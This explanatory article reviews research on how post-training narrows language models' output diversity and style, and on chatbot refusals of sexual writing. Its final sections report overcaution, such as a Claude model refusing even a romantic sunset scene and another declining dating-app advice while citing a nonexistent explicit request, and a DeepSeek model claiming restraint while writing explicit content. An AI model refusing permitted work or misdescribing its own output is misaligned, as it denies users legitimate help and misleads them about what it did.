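Three more models belong to the Instruct line of assistants, which answer directly. The line's roughly 2.2 million fine-tuning examples contain no written reasoning and come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Some examples teach the model to call outside software. Preference tuning used about 260,000 pairs, some from longer conversations. The other six models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

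The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The figure of −38 is easy to misread, because Instruct's fine-tuning made the answers more varied. It started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. The Think model had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and fine-tuning on the Instruct examples raised that to 62%.

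The two lines end with nearly the same variety. On average, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 from either finished model amounted to about 1.8. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The base model's answers were somewhat more varied at the recommended settings, so the loss is slightly larger than the table shows.

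Most of the RL-Zero models had barely changed from the base model, which makes their 93% less impressive. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. One exception, trained for longer on code, solved about two thirds of a set of programming problems that the base model mostly failed. Its answers overall stayed varied, but its correct programs were more alike than the base model's few correct ones.

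### More varied words, more similar stories

The results for story prompts are the most relevant to complaints about bland writing. Both finished models, Think and Instruct, used more varied wording than the base model but told fewer distinct stories. From the base model to the finished Think model, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 out of 16 to 2.6. The finished Instruct model had almost identical scores.

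Part of the rise in the wording score probably comes from the test settings. The base model scored 0.36 for wording at its recommended temperature, compared with 0.23 at the lower temperature used in the test, which suggests that the lower temperature made it repeat phrases.

The language model GPT-4.1 mini judged the finished models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. No people rated the stories, and the base model is easy to beat because it hasn't learned to treat a prompt as a request. The comparisons also provide very little evidence about variety, because each one used a single story from each model and couldn't account for how closely the winner resembled the other 15 from the same model.

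### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

Some of the variety in a model's answers is just error. A model that gets half of its sums wrong will look more varied than one that always gets them right. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones.

On the school mathematics problems, the base model scored 0.172 over all answers and 0.135 over correct ones. The finished Think model scored 0.051 and 0.050. Overall diversity therefore fell by 0.121, and diversity among correct answers fell by 0.085, so

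0.085 / 0.121 ≈ 70%

of the drop remains once the wrong answers are gone. The paper's own summary figures for mathematics are a little lower, at 57% to 64%. They are 83% for instructions with checkable requirements and under 10% for one set of programming problems. For another set of programming problems, the paper gives 38%, but the scores in its tables imply 62% to 65%.

These percentages are also rough because the correct-only score can be computed only for problems with at least two correct answers, and the base model often produced fewer. Its score therefore comes mostly from the easier problems.

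The narrowing did little harm, at least on school mathematics. The base model got about 95% of the problems right in one or more of its 16 answers, about the same as the finished models. Post-training mainly taught the model to reliably give an answer it could already find some of the time.

Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't show how many of the lost stories were any good. Model-written stories can instead be compared with human writing. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of 3,353 published and amateur stories to four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. Each checkpoint wrote five continuations of every opening, from several cut-off points.

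For stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's style varied six times as much from one story to the next as the human writers' did. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this variation to 0.84 times the human level, and preference tuning reduced it to about half. Much of the variety lost at first was therefore in excess of the human level, but post-training went on to reduce variety well below that level.

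The emotional content followed the same pattern. The base model put conflict in about 47% of sentences, compared with about 20% in the human text, and the finished model put it in 7.5%. Neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model to 45% in the finished model, compared with 29% in the human text. These figures come from automatic classifiers, and the team did not ask readers whether the stories felt flat.

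### Is the example data to blame?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training data composition determines where diversity collapses. They blame the Think line's steep early loss on its use of only two teacher models, and advise developers to collect example answers from more.

Their comparison can't establish this. Instruct was trained on both sets of examples, one after the other, and nobody knows how it would have turned out if it had been trained only on its own set. The two sets also differ in their topics, whether they contain written reasoning, and which models wrote them. Any of these differences could matter more than the number of teachers.

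The broader examples also had almost no benefit on the five tasks that would matter most to someone chatting with a model: everyday requests, instructions with checkable requirements, stories, contested values and real users' questions. On those tasks, Think had lost an average of 57% of its diversity by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct had lost 55%. On the other ten tasks, mostly summaries, mathematics and code, the averages were 65% and 29%. The paper describes the gap as uniform across all 15 tasks, but Instruct had lost more than Think on two of the five conversational and creative ones.

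Karouzos and colleagues also forced the Think models to skip reasoning before answering, to test whether that reasoning makes answers alike. Variety largely failed to recover on most tasks, but on summaries of Reddit posts the finished model's semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This contradicts their report that variety did not recover on any task. The summaries also got much worse, so skipping the reasoning is not a remedy, but the format evidently made some difference to variety.

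A proper test would fine-tune the same base model on the same prompts and change only who wrote the answers. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) comes fairly close. In its experiment, small models learned from the same number of example solutions, written by one to five teachers, and then went through the same reinforcement learning. Models with five teachers beat models with one in all eight comparisons. But models with two teachers did better on average than models with five, solving 59.0% of problems within 64 attempts compared with 55.3%. This is some evidence against the idea that two teachers are too few, although the experiment counted solved problems and did not measure how varied the answers were.

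*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* offers more direct evidence against the idea. It examines a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a worked solution. The researchers trained models using several collections of solutions, some much more varied than others, and all the models had low semantic diversity. This shows that varied examples are not always enough, though it doesn't refute Karouzos and colleagues, because the method differs from ordinary fine-tuning.

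The training method can affect how varied a model's output is even when the examples stay the same. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the standard formula for the prediction penalty with a new one. In one illustration, a model with 12 billion parameters was trained on the same examples with each formula, and the new one led to noticeably more varied completions.

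### Which stage removes the most variety

An earlier paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. RLHF coped better with unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied outputs. For some years, this made preference tuning seem the obvious cause of lost variety.

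*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with versions given different amounts of post-training. Some of the tests were games in which predictable players do worse. In hide-and-seek, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always searched the hiding place the model was most likely to choose.

*I've Seen How This Goes* traces the variety of answers from an Olmo 2 model with 7 billion parameters through post-training. A second language model reads ten answers in a row, and the set scores low if the later answers are easy to predict from the earlier ones. The scoring also penalizes gibberish, which would otherwise count as highly varied.

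The table puts these results next to those from *Narrative Flattening*. Higher numbers mean more variety or, in the games, better results against the opponent.

| Source and measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I've Seen How This Goes*: ten answers to one prompt | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| *Narrative Flattening*: style from story to story (human = 1) | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
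| *Narrative Flattening*: five continuations of one opening (base = 1) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.37–0.43 |
| West and Potts: hide-and-seek, wins minus losses (%) | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |
| West and Potts: rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses (%) | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |

The stage that reduces variety most differs from case to case. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in the first two rows, and preference tuning did in the third and fifth. Even within *Narrative Flattening*, the stage depends on whether the comparison is between different stories or between several continuations of the same one. The earlier *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise found that supervised and reward-based tuning affect different kinds of diversity. The final round of reinforcement learning had little effect in any row.

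The first drop is also the hardest to interpret. The base models received plain text, while the later checkpoints received the same material in a chat format, which may itself make answers more alike. Li, Zhu and colleagues warn that their first step combines the effects of training and format, and that they can't say which data or rewards caused the narrowing.

Some evidence that preference data plays a role in the loss of variety comes from the words models repeat. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained words from a list of 11, including "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are rare in published fiction and in pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all four models' developers probably used. This doesn't prove that the preference data is the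 source, but it makes the pretraining corpus an unlikely one.

West and Potts also asked people to judge poems, which provides a check on the automatic judge that so heavily preferred the finished Olmo models. For each of four topics, crowdworkers compared five four-line poems from the base model with five from each of two post-trained models. On every topic, the poem rated most original came from the base model and the one rated most pleasant came from a post-trained model. The overall favorite came from a post-trained model on three topics and from the base model on one. The crowdworkers' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The comparison covered only 60 poems, but it supports the theory that developers who train on people's preferences can unintentionally make their models less original.

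### Lost habits and lost abilities

A model that shows little variety across repeated answers may still be able to produce the alternatives. When West and Potts asked for one random number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favored 7. When they asked for ten numbers in a row, the same models gave a much more even spread.

Stronger training can damage the ability too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting a different cultural value, such as personal freedom or loyalty to a group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side, using supervised fine-tuning for all three and preference-based methods for some.

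With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question, including those on topics left out of training. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to. Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. In most, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. The ability to take the other side lasted longer when the models wrote answers in their own words, but it eventually declined there too.

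The loss was at least partly reversible. When Dierking and colleagues trained the models only to recognize which answer matched which view, the models regained much of their ability to argue the other side, so they had evidently kept most of what they needed to do it. Their default mostly stayed the same.

The experiment was deliberately extreme, since commercial developers don't train a model on thousands of examples that all take the same side of one disagreement. It also concerned values, not registers. But if post-training affects crude or informal language similarly, a chatbot that fails to write a dirty joke even when the prompt spells out the style may have learned plenty from its corpus and lost access to them later. A tester who sees only the finished chatbot could easily mistake that loss for a coverage gap.

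## Comparisons of chatbot prose with human writing

Comparing checkpoints shows how post-training changes a model, but not how much the finished assistant's writing differs from human writing. Linguists measure that difference by counting how often words and grammatical features appear in matching samples of human and model text.

### Grammar and vocabulary

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared how six models and human authors continued the same 12,000 English texts, which included academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, speech, and film and television scripts. The researchers gave each model roughly the first 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style and tone. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

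The table shows how often GPT-4o used five of the features.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling at the crowd, she sat down" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied surprised nobody" | 2.6 |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Paired words or phrases | "bright and cheerful" | 1.9 |
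| Passive with no agent | "The window was broken" | about 0.5 |

All four instruction-tuned models overused the first four features, which are typical of dense, noun-heavy prose. The Llama base models used most features at close to human rates. A simple classifier could tell their text from human text only about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the instruction-tuned models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

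The assistants also overused certain words. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Such words might suit some novels, but the model also used them in news stories and academic articles. By contrast, instruction-tuned models used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

The figures for obscenities may understate the gap. Reinhart and colleagues kept only the 8,290 texts for which all six models gave a usable answer, and some of the unusable answers were refusals. If crude passages led to more refusals, the comparison left out some of the texts on which the assistants differed most from people.

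This experiment tests more than default style because the prompt asked for a particular style and supplied 500 words of it. The assistants still drifted towards dense prose, so a vague prompt can't be the explanation.

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) instead described a situation and left each model to work out the appropriate register. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, which were Apertus 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, and two sizes each of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The five registers were conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, stories and news.

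They counted 67 features in each text and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the human and model texts:

MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

Here k measures how similar two texts' feature counts are, from near 0 for very different texts to 1 for identical counts. If a model wrote just like people, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. Two samples of human writing typically differed by no more than about 0.0025. Every model's distance from human writing exceeded that in every register, and the distances were generally much larger for conversation than for how-to articles.

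In conversation, all the models' language was more informational and less personally involved than people's. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually reduced the difference only a little. The difference could reflect the shortage of everyday speech in training data, but Nieth and colleagues didn't test base models, so post-training can't be ruled out as the cause.

### Imitating people on social media

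*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on writing one-sentence replies in the style of particular users on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (each in base and instruction-tuned versions), Llama 3.1 70B, Apertus 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B.

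When the prompt included a description of the user, a trained classifier distinguished model replies from human ones at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The base models of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect.

Giving the models descriptions of users hardly helped them sound human. Giving them ten of the user's real replies worked better, and adding relevant earlier posts helped further. In the best setups, the classifier's accuracy on most base models fell to between 75% and 85%. But while the style of the replies became more human, their meaning became less similar to what the user had actually written.

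Toxicity was among the features that best distinguished nearly every model's text from human writing. Words for positive emotion, affection and optimism also helped distinguish them, as did words for aggression and power on Reddit. Better prompts removed many of these differences, but positive emotion still distinguished the models on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion did on Reddit. The paper doesn't report whether the models were more or less toxic than the people they imitated. GPT-4o and Llama's longer texts contained few obscenities, which suggests the models were less toxic, but that is a guess based on different models and a different task.

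A classifier can find differences that readers miss. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed people a real Reddit conversation beside a generated one and asked which was human. Pagan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that generated conversations can fool people, and argue that human judges overlook subtle differences in emotion and style.

### Newer models and the word "corporate"

Chatbots' writing styles change between releases, so results for GPT-4o may not describe current chatbots. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models. A model's style can also change while its name stays the same, as when Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version in September 2026.

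Some differences from human writing have persisted in newer models. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that software could still distinguish text by Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini from human writing. Variety of vocabulary was the best clue for Gemini but the fourth best for GPT. *StoryScope* (2026) found that the AI-written stories in a collection of 61,608 stated their themes more openly, linked causes and effects more neatly and stuck more closely to chronological order.

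The most current comparison comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models and asked other models to identify the developer of each text and explain the answer. The explanations from Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon largely agreed:

- GPT models hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence and like aphorisms.
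- Claude models have a dry wit, treat opposing views charitably and end quietly.
- Gemini models pile up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and invent named sources in news articles.

These profiles compare the companies' models with one another, not with people. They also come from prompts for fairly formal writing, so they may not apply to casual conversation.

The label "corporate" fits some of these traits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a model's help had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays they wrote alone. Impersonal, noun-heavy prose with no swearing resembles a company newsletter. GPT's hedging could read as legal caution, and Gemini's clichés as advertising copy.

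Many formal texts are impersonal and full of nouns. Reinhart's notes, *llm style*, describe the style of GPT-4o and Llama 3 as more academic, which is only partly right because academic writers use plenty of passives and GPT-4o avoids them. Words like "tapestry" and "palpable" also don't belong in a journal article or a shareholder letter. The usual chatbot style is better described as formal, dense and impersonal, with literary decoration.

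None of these comparisons included company writing, so none directly tests whether chatbot prose is "corporate". Researchers could test this with Nieth and colleagues' method by asking a chatbot ordinary questions without specifying a style, then measuring whether its answers were closer to press releases and help pages than to textbooks, journalism or fiction. Even a close match wouldn't show that the model had learned the style from company pages, which are a minority of web text.

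### Similar answers from different companies

*Artificial Hivemind* studied whether models give similar answers, as distinct from writing in a similar style. It collected 26,070 open-ended requests that real users had sent to GPT-4 and selected 100 for its main tests, including requests for slogans, product descriptions and ideas. Its main results cover 25 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, each of which answered all 100 requests 50 times.

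In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to the request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, and 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The corporate tone fits the request, which was for marketing copy. Two Qwen models gave identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

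A similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it seems next to the 0.1 to 0.2 usual for answers to unrelated requests, because two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and many words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* therefore examined answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Pairs of these answers had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original research exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this baseline.

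The critique also counted ideas directly in responses to a request for a metaphor about time. Of the responses from 43 of the original project's open models, 90.2% compared time to a river, as did 80.5% of those from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the newer responses listed several metaphors, and among those that gave only one, the share was 85.1%. Responses about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so most requests probably produce less repetition.

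People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also repeat one another. The critique's team tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Wenger and Kenett provide some evidence on this. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) summarizes their finding that answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people on standard creativity tasks.

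### Web text, synthetic data or preference tuning?

*Artificial Hivemind* suggests that shared data or contamination from synthetic text may cause the similarity between models, but it doesn't test either explanation. Similar preference tuning is another possible cause.

Shared web text can't easily explain why models are more alike than people, unless similar filters have narrowed every developer's data in the same way. Developers draw on much the same text, so their models should learn the same popular metaphors, but a model that reproduced the whole range of human answers in the right proportions would be about as varied as people. If filtering were the main cause, base models from different companies should already be unusually similar.

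Synthetic data could spread one model's habits to another. Desai and colleagues found signs of this in recent Chinese models. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts from Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those from Kimi K2.6 to their developer, Moonshot. But the three best-performing models each attributed at least 89% of texts from the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. The same happened with GLM-5.3. This fits Anthropic's reports that several Chinese developers trained models on Claude's output.

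Misattribution alone is weak evidence of a similar style, because a model that doesn't recognize a style may just name a famous developer. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also attributed most texts from the older Kimi K2 to Claude. The reasons they gave are stronger evidence, because they cited many more of Claude's particular traits, such as its dry wit, in Kimi K3's texts than in Kimi K2's. A separate statistical analysis of style found a similar shift.

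Synthetic data doesn't always make a model sound less human, though. The Qwen models that Nieth and colleagues tested had learned partly from synthetic text and other models, yet they were among the closest to human writing. Leading companies' models also still differ in style. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. These models could still express similar ideas in their different styles.

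Preference tuning can amplify a small shared tendency. Suppose two companies' base models each compare time to a river in half of their metaphors, a thief in a quarter and a weaver in a quarter. They will pick the same metaphor 37.5% of the time. If tuning on the ratings of people who prefer familiar text squares these probabilities, as in the earlier coffee example, the shares become 67%, 17% and 17%, and the chance of a match rises to 50%. Similar web text and raters with similar tastes are enough to produce this effect, even if the companies share no synthetic data or ratings.

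The best way to separate these explanations would be to put base models trained on different corpora through the same post-training, then put one base model through several companies' post-training. Whichever stage the more similar set of finished models shared would be the one that contributes more. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) says that finding the causes of poor readability would ideally mean studying leading models during post-training, which isn't feasible at scale.

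### The case of "delve"

After ChatGPT's release, "delve" suddenly became more common in scientific abstracts and became the best-known sign of AI writing. There are three popular explanations for why models use it so often. The word might be common in the scientific text they learn from, the people who rate their answers might speak a variety of English in which it is ordinary, or raters of any background might like answers that contain it. Juzek and Ward considered several of these explanations in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) and ran a larger test the following year.

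For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The abstracts dated from 2020, before chatbots could have influenced them. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 124.9 times in the instruction-tuned model's, a 29-fold increase. Of 32 words that other researchers had linked to AI writing, 28 were more common in the instruction-tuned model's text.

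Llama's base model didn't overuse the words that the instruction-tuned model did, which is good evidence that pretraining frequency isn't the main cause, at least for Llama. It doesn't show that preference tuning is the cause, because the instruction-tuned model had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward consider supervised fine-tuning an unlikely source, but if another chatbot wrote the example answers, they could easily contain the words that chatbot overuses.

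The researchers then tested whether raters like the words that had become more common after post-training. They had the instruction-tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length. One version in each pair had many of these words, and the other had few. Participants chose the version with more of them 52.4% of the time.

The paper calls this preference highly significant, but its main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points:

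(52.4 − 50) / 1.6 = 1.5

The 52.4% result is 1.5 standard errors from an even split, so it could well be chance. The paper reports a far more impressive figure, but it comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%.

Even if the preference is real, it looks too small to explain the change in Llama. Preference tuning usually assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference in their rewards:

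P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A 52.4% preference implies a reward difference of about 0.096. With β at 0.1, tuning under the earlier formula would multiply the odds of the favored abstract over the other by exp(0.96), or about 2.6. That is well short of the 29-fold rise in "underscore". Real raters may have stronger preferences, or developers may use a weaker penalty, but this experiment doesn't show either.

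The experiment also provides no direct evidence about "delve". Juzek and Ward removed every version containing one of 21 notorious AI words because people had begun to dislike them. People may have begun to dislike "nuanced" too, since participants chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word.

The explanation based on raters' dialect of English remains unproven. About 90% of the participants came from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, a mix chosen to resemble the workforce many developers hire. Without a comparison group from elsewhere, the experiment can't show whether dialect matters. Juzek and Ward also suggest that the raters' youth could matter, or that people skimming unfamiliar text take impressive words as a sign of quality.

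Newer models no longer use "delve" or "intricate", according to *Beyond Via* (2026). Scientific writing contains more of these words than it did before ChatGPT, so a model that simply copied their frequency should now use them more. Their disappearance suggests that developers changed something after pretraining, perhaps on purpose. Such a change can remove a notorious word without making the prose less formal.

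### Average preferences and dull prose

Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, argues that training methods and the market cause problems in AI prose beyond a few odd words. In *Why AI writing is mid*, published in Interconnects, he argues that good writing needs a distinctive voice and that developers have little reason to produce one. They have to balance style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, which are easier to measure. They also train models to avoid strong opinions. People who create training data often earn a fixed amount per item, which encourages them to rush past writing that takes time to appreciate.

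Averaging preferences adds to the problem. Suppose five readers score two paragraphs, one plain and one unusual, out of 10. All five give the plain one 6, while the unusual one gets 10, 9, 4, 3 and 3. The plain paragraph has the higher average, 6 to 5.8, and three of the five readers prefer it. A model trained on either the averages or the majority preference will learn to write like the plain paragraph, although two readers loved the unusual one.

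*Artificial Hivemind* offers some support for this concern. Using 25 human ratings for each of many answers, it found that automatic judges, including the reward models used in training, matched those ratings less well when people disagreed. West and Potts's poetry comparison is also consistent with the concern, since people's overall preferences tracked pleasantness and not originality.

The argument that users won't pay for better prose is harder to assess. Lambert's main example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better prose but was too slow and expensive to keep. This shows that better prose wasn't enough to keep one expensive model available, but it doesn't show that users won't pay for better prose. Developers do put some effort into style. Wu and colleagues describe a September 2026 note in which OpenAI showed how newer GPT-6 models avoid stock terms and awkward phrases, though it used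 selected examples rather than an independent test.

Lambert also concedes that literary prose would be worse for most practical uses. Someone who wants to know why a printer won't connect doesn't need a distinctive voice. Chatbot prose may be mediocre partly because chatbots use the same default style for troubleshooting and love letters.

Several experiments could test the argument. A developer could train two copies of a model, one on everyone's ratings and the other on ratings from readers who share a taste, then ask new readers with that taste to compare the copies' writing without knowing which copy produced it. Paying some raters by the hour and others by the item would show whether haste leads raters to prefer plainer answers. Lambert proposes rebuilding post-training around writing alone. If a base model capable of better prose still wrote dully after that training, commercial incentives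 would be a much less convincing explanation.

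## Explicit writing in deployed chatbots: refusal or lack of skill

A chatbot that refuses to write a love scene gives readers no prose to judge.

### Refusals, fades and clumsy scenes

An outright refusal usually reflects company policy. The developer may have trained the model to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the request before the model received it.

When a chatbot's scene fades out before the sex, trained avoidance is a more likely cause than lack of skill. The model accepts the request and writes the characters and their conversation, then skips the explicit part. It could have learned this from example answers that always stop there, or from raters who preferred such answers. But many published romances also fade out, so this could just be a default style.

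An explicit scene that misuses common slang or loses track of where the characters are suggests that the training data lacked examples of such writing. Dull prose alone doesn't suggest this, because chatbots also write dull scenes about dinner parties. Post-training can also damage a skill that the base model had, as Dierking and colleagues found with arguments about values.

### A test with three versions of one model

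Researchers could separate these causes by comparing a base model, its assistant version, and a copy of the base model fine-tuned on published love scenes between adults. Each version would continue the same story openings. Readers who know the genre, but not which version wrote what, would sort the results into refusals, fade-outs and complete scenes, then rate the complete ones. Knowing the genre matters because predictability isn't necessarily a fault in erotica, as Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) point out in *AI Fiction in the Wild*.

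| Base model | Assistant | Fine-tuned version | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good scene | Refuses | Good scene | Policy |
| Good scene | Fades out | Good scene | Trained avoidance or default style |
| Good scene | Clumsy scene | Good scene | Skill damaged in post-training |
| Clumsy scene | Clumsy scene | Good scene | Missing examples |
| Clumsy scene | Clumsy scene | Clumsy scene | Weak model, or too little fine-tuning |

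If the base model writes explicit scenes clumsily and the assistant refuses to write them, both policy and missing training examples may be responsible. Lifting the policy would then reveal the lack of skill.

The test needs two controls. Every version should also write a scene of the same length about something else, such as a family quarrel, to show whether it is bad only at love scenes or at fiction generally. Another copy of the base model should be trained on an equal amount of fiction without sex, since training on any fiction might improve the love scenes.

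Chess experiments by Marosi and Antal suggest that a model can improve after very little fine-tuning without having had the knowledge beforehand. Their models quickly picked up a rule they had never learned. Testing whether the base model understands the relevant vocabulary before fine-tuning would be more informative than measuring how quickly it improves.

Outsiders can run this test only on models whose base versions are public, so the studies of commercial chatbots below can show what a chatbot does, but usually not why it does it.

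### How chatbots respond to sexual role-play

Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, gave four chatbots 20 role-play requests in April and May 2025, five at each of four levels of explicitness, from a romantic sunset to graphic sex. Lai scored each response from 0, a flat refusal, to 4, a description of sexual activity.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, including the sunset scene. GPT-4o wrote the romantic scenes and politely steered away from more explicit ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote scenes at the first two levels, gave mixed responses at the third and refused everything at the fourth.

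For one mildly suggestive request, Claude scored 0, GPT-4o scored 1, and Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 4. So Gemini described sexual activity when the user had only hinted at it, yet it refused every graphic request. It didn't refuse because it was completely unable to write about sex, although it might still write a graphic scene badly.

Lai describes DeepSeek as inconsistent and says it sometimes claimed to be keeping things respectful while writing explicit content. Some of the inconsistency may come from the scoring. The paper presents one DeepSeek response first as a categorical refusal and later as an example of explicit content. It describes another as explicit engagement but lists its score as 1, which is meant for polite refusals. These two doubtful scores matter because each level has only five requests.

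Most of the requests also asked the chatbot to play the user's girlfriend, which is different from asking for a love scene in a novel. Developers may object to one more than the other. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who was more worried about romantic relationships with AI than about erotica, because such relationships could leave users vulnerable to the company.

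### A vendor's test with fiction

Novelcrafter, which sells writing software, ran an informal test in June 2026 that comes closer to ordinary fiction. Its staff gave each model the characters and setting of a small novel and asked for a scene, without any special prompting to encourage explicit content. Novelcrafter's *NSFW Model Testing Details* gives these ratings for sexual scenes:

| Model | Suggestive scene | Sex described, but not graphically |
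|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Needs guidance | Uncensored |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needs guidance | Avoids |
| DeepSeek 4 Flash | Uncensored | Needs guidance |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Uncensored | Moderated or refused |
| GPT-5.5 | Avoids | Avoids |
| Grok 4.3 | Avoids | Avoids |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Uncensored | Needs guidance |

Neither Gemini nor GPT-5.5 produced the second kind of scene. Gemini refused, while GPT-5.5 softened or redirected the scene, so a study that counted only refusals would have rated GPT-5.5 as fully compliant. GPT-5.5 readily wrote most of the violent and abusive scenes, so its avoidance seems specific to sex.

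Grok's results are harder to interpret. It gave short summaries instead of scenes in most categories, and the testers thought its prose was poor. That could be avoidance, weak writing or both.

Kate, a Novelcrafter writer, explains in *Designing tests for NSFW models* that people rated the passages subjectively, usually from a single attempt, and did not assess prose quality. Opus 4.6 needed more help with the milder scene than with the more explicit one, which may well be due to chance. The test can therefore illustrate the difference between avoidance and refusal, but it can't reliably rank the models.

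### Questions about sex and health

Chatbots can also refuse requests that aren't explicit. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, describes an early 2024 version of Claude that declined to recommend apps for casual dating. Claude said its design prevented it from engaging with explicit sexual content, although the user hadn't asked for any. A chatbot's own explanation for a refusal is therefore poor evidence of the actual policy.

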